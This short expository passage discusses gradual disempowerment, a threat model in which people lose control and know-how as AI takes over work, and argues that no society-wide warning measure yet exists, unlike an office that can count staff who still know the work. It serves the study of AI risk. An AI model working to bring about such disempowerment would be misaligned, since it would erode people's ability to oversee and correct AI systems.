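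As of late 2026, no measure gives a usable warning of gradual disempowerment. A warning needs a measurable quantity, a level at which it becomes dangerous, and enough time to respond. Researchers have many candidates for the quantity but no agreed danger level for a whole society. A single office is much easier, because its managers can count the staff who still know the work, estimate how many they need to train replacements, and act before the number falls too low.
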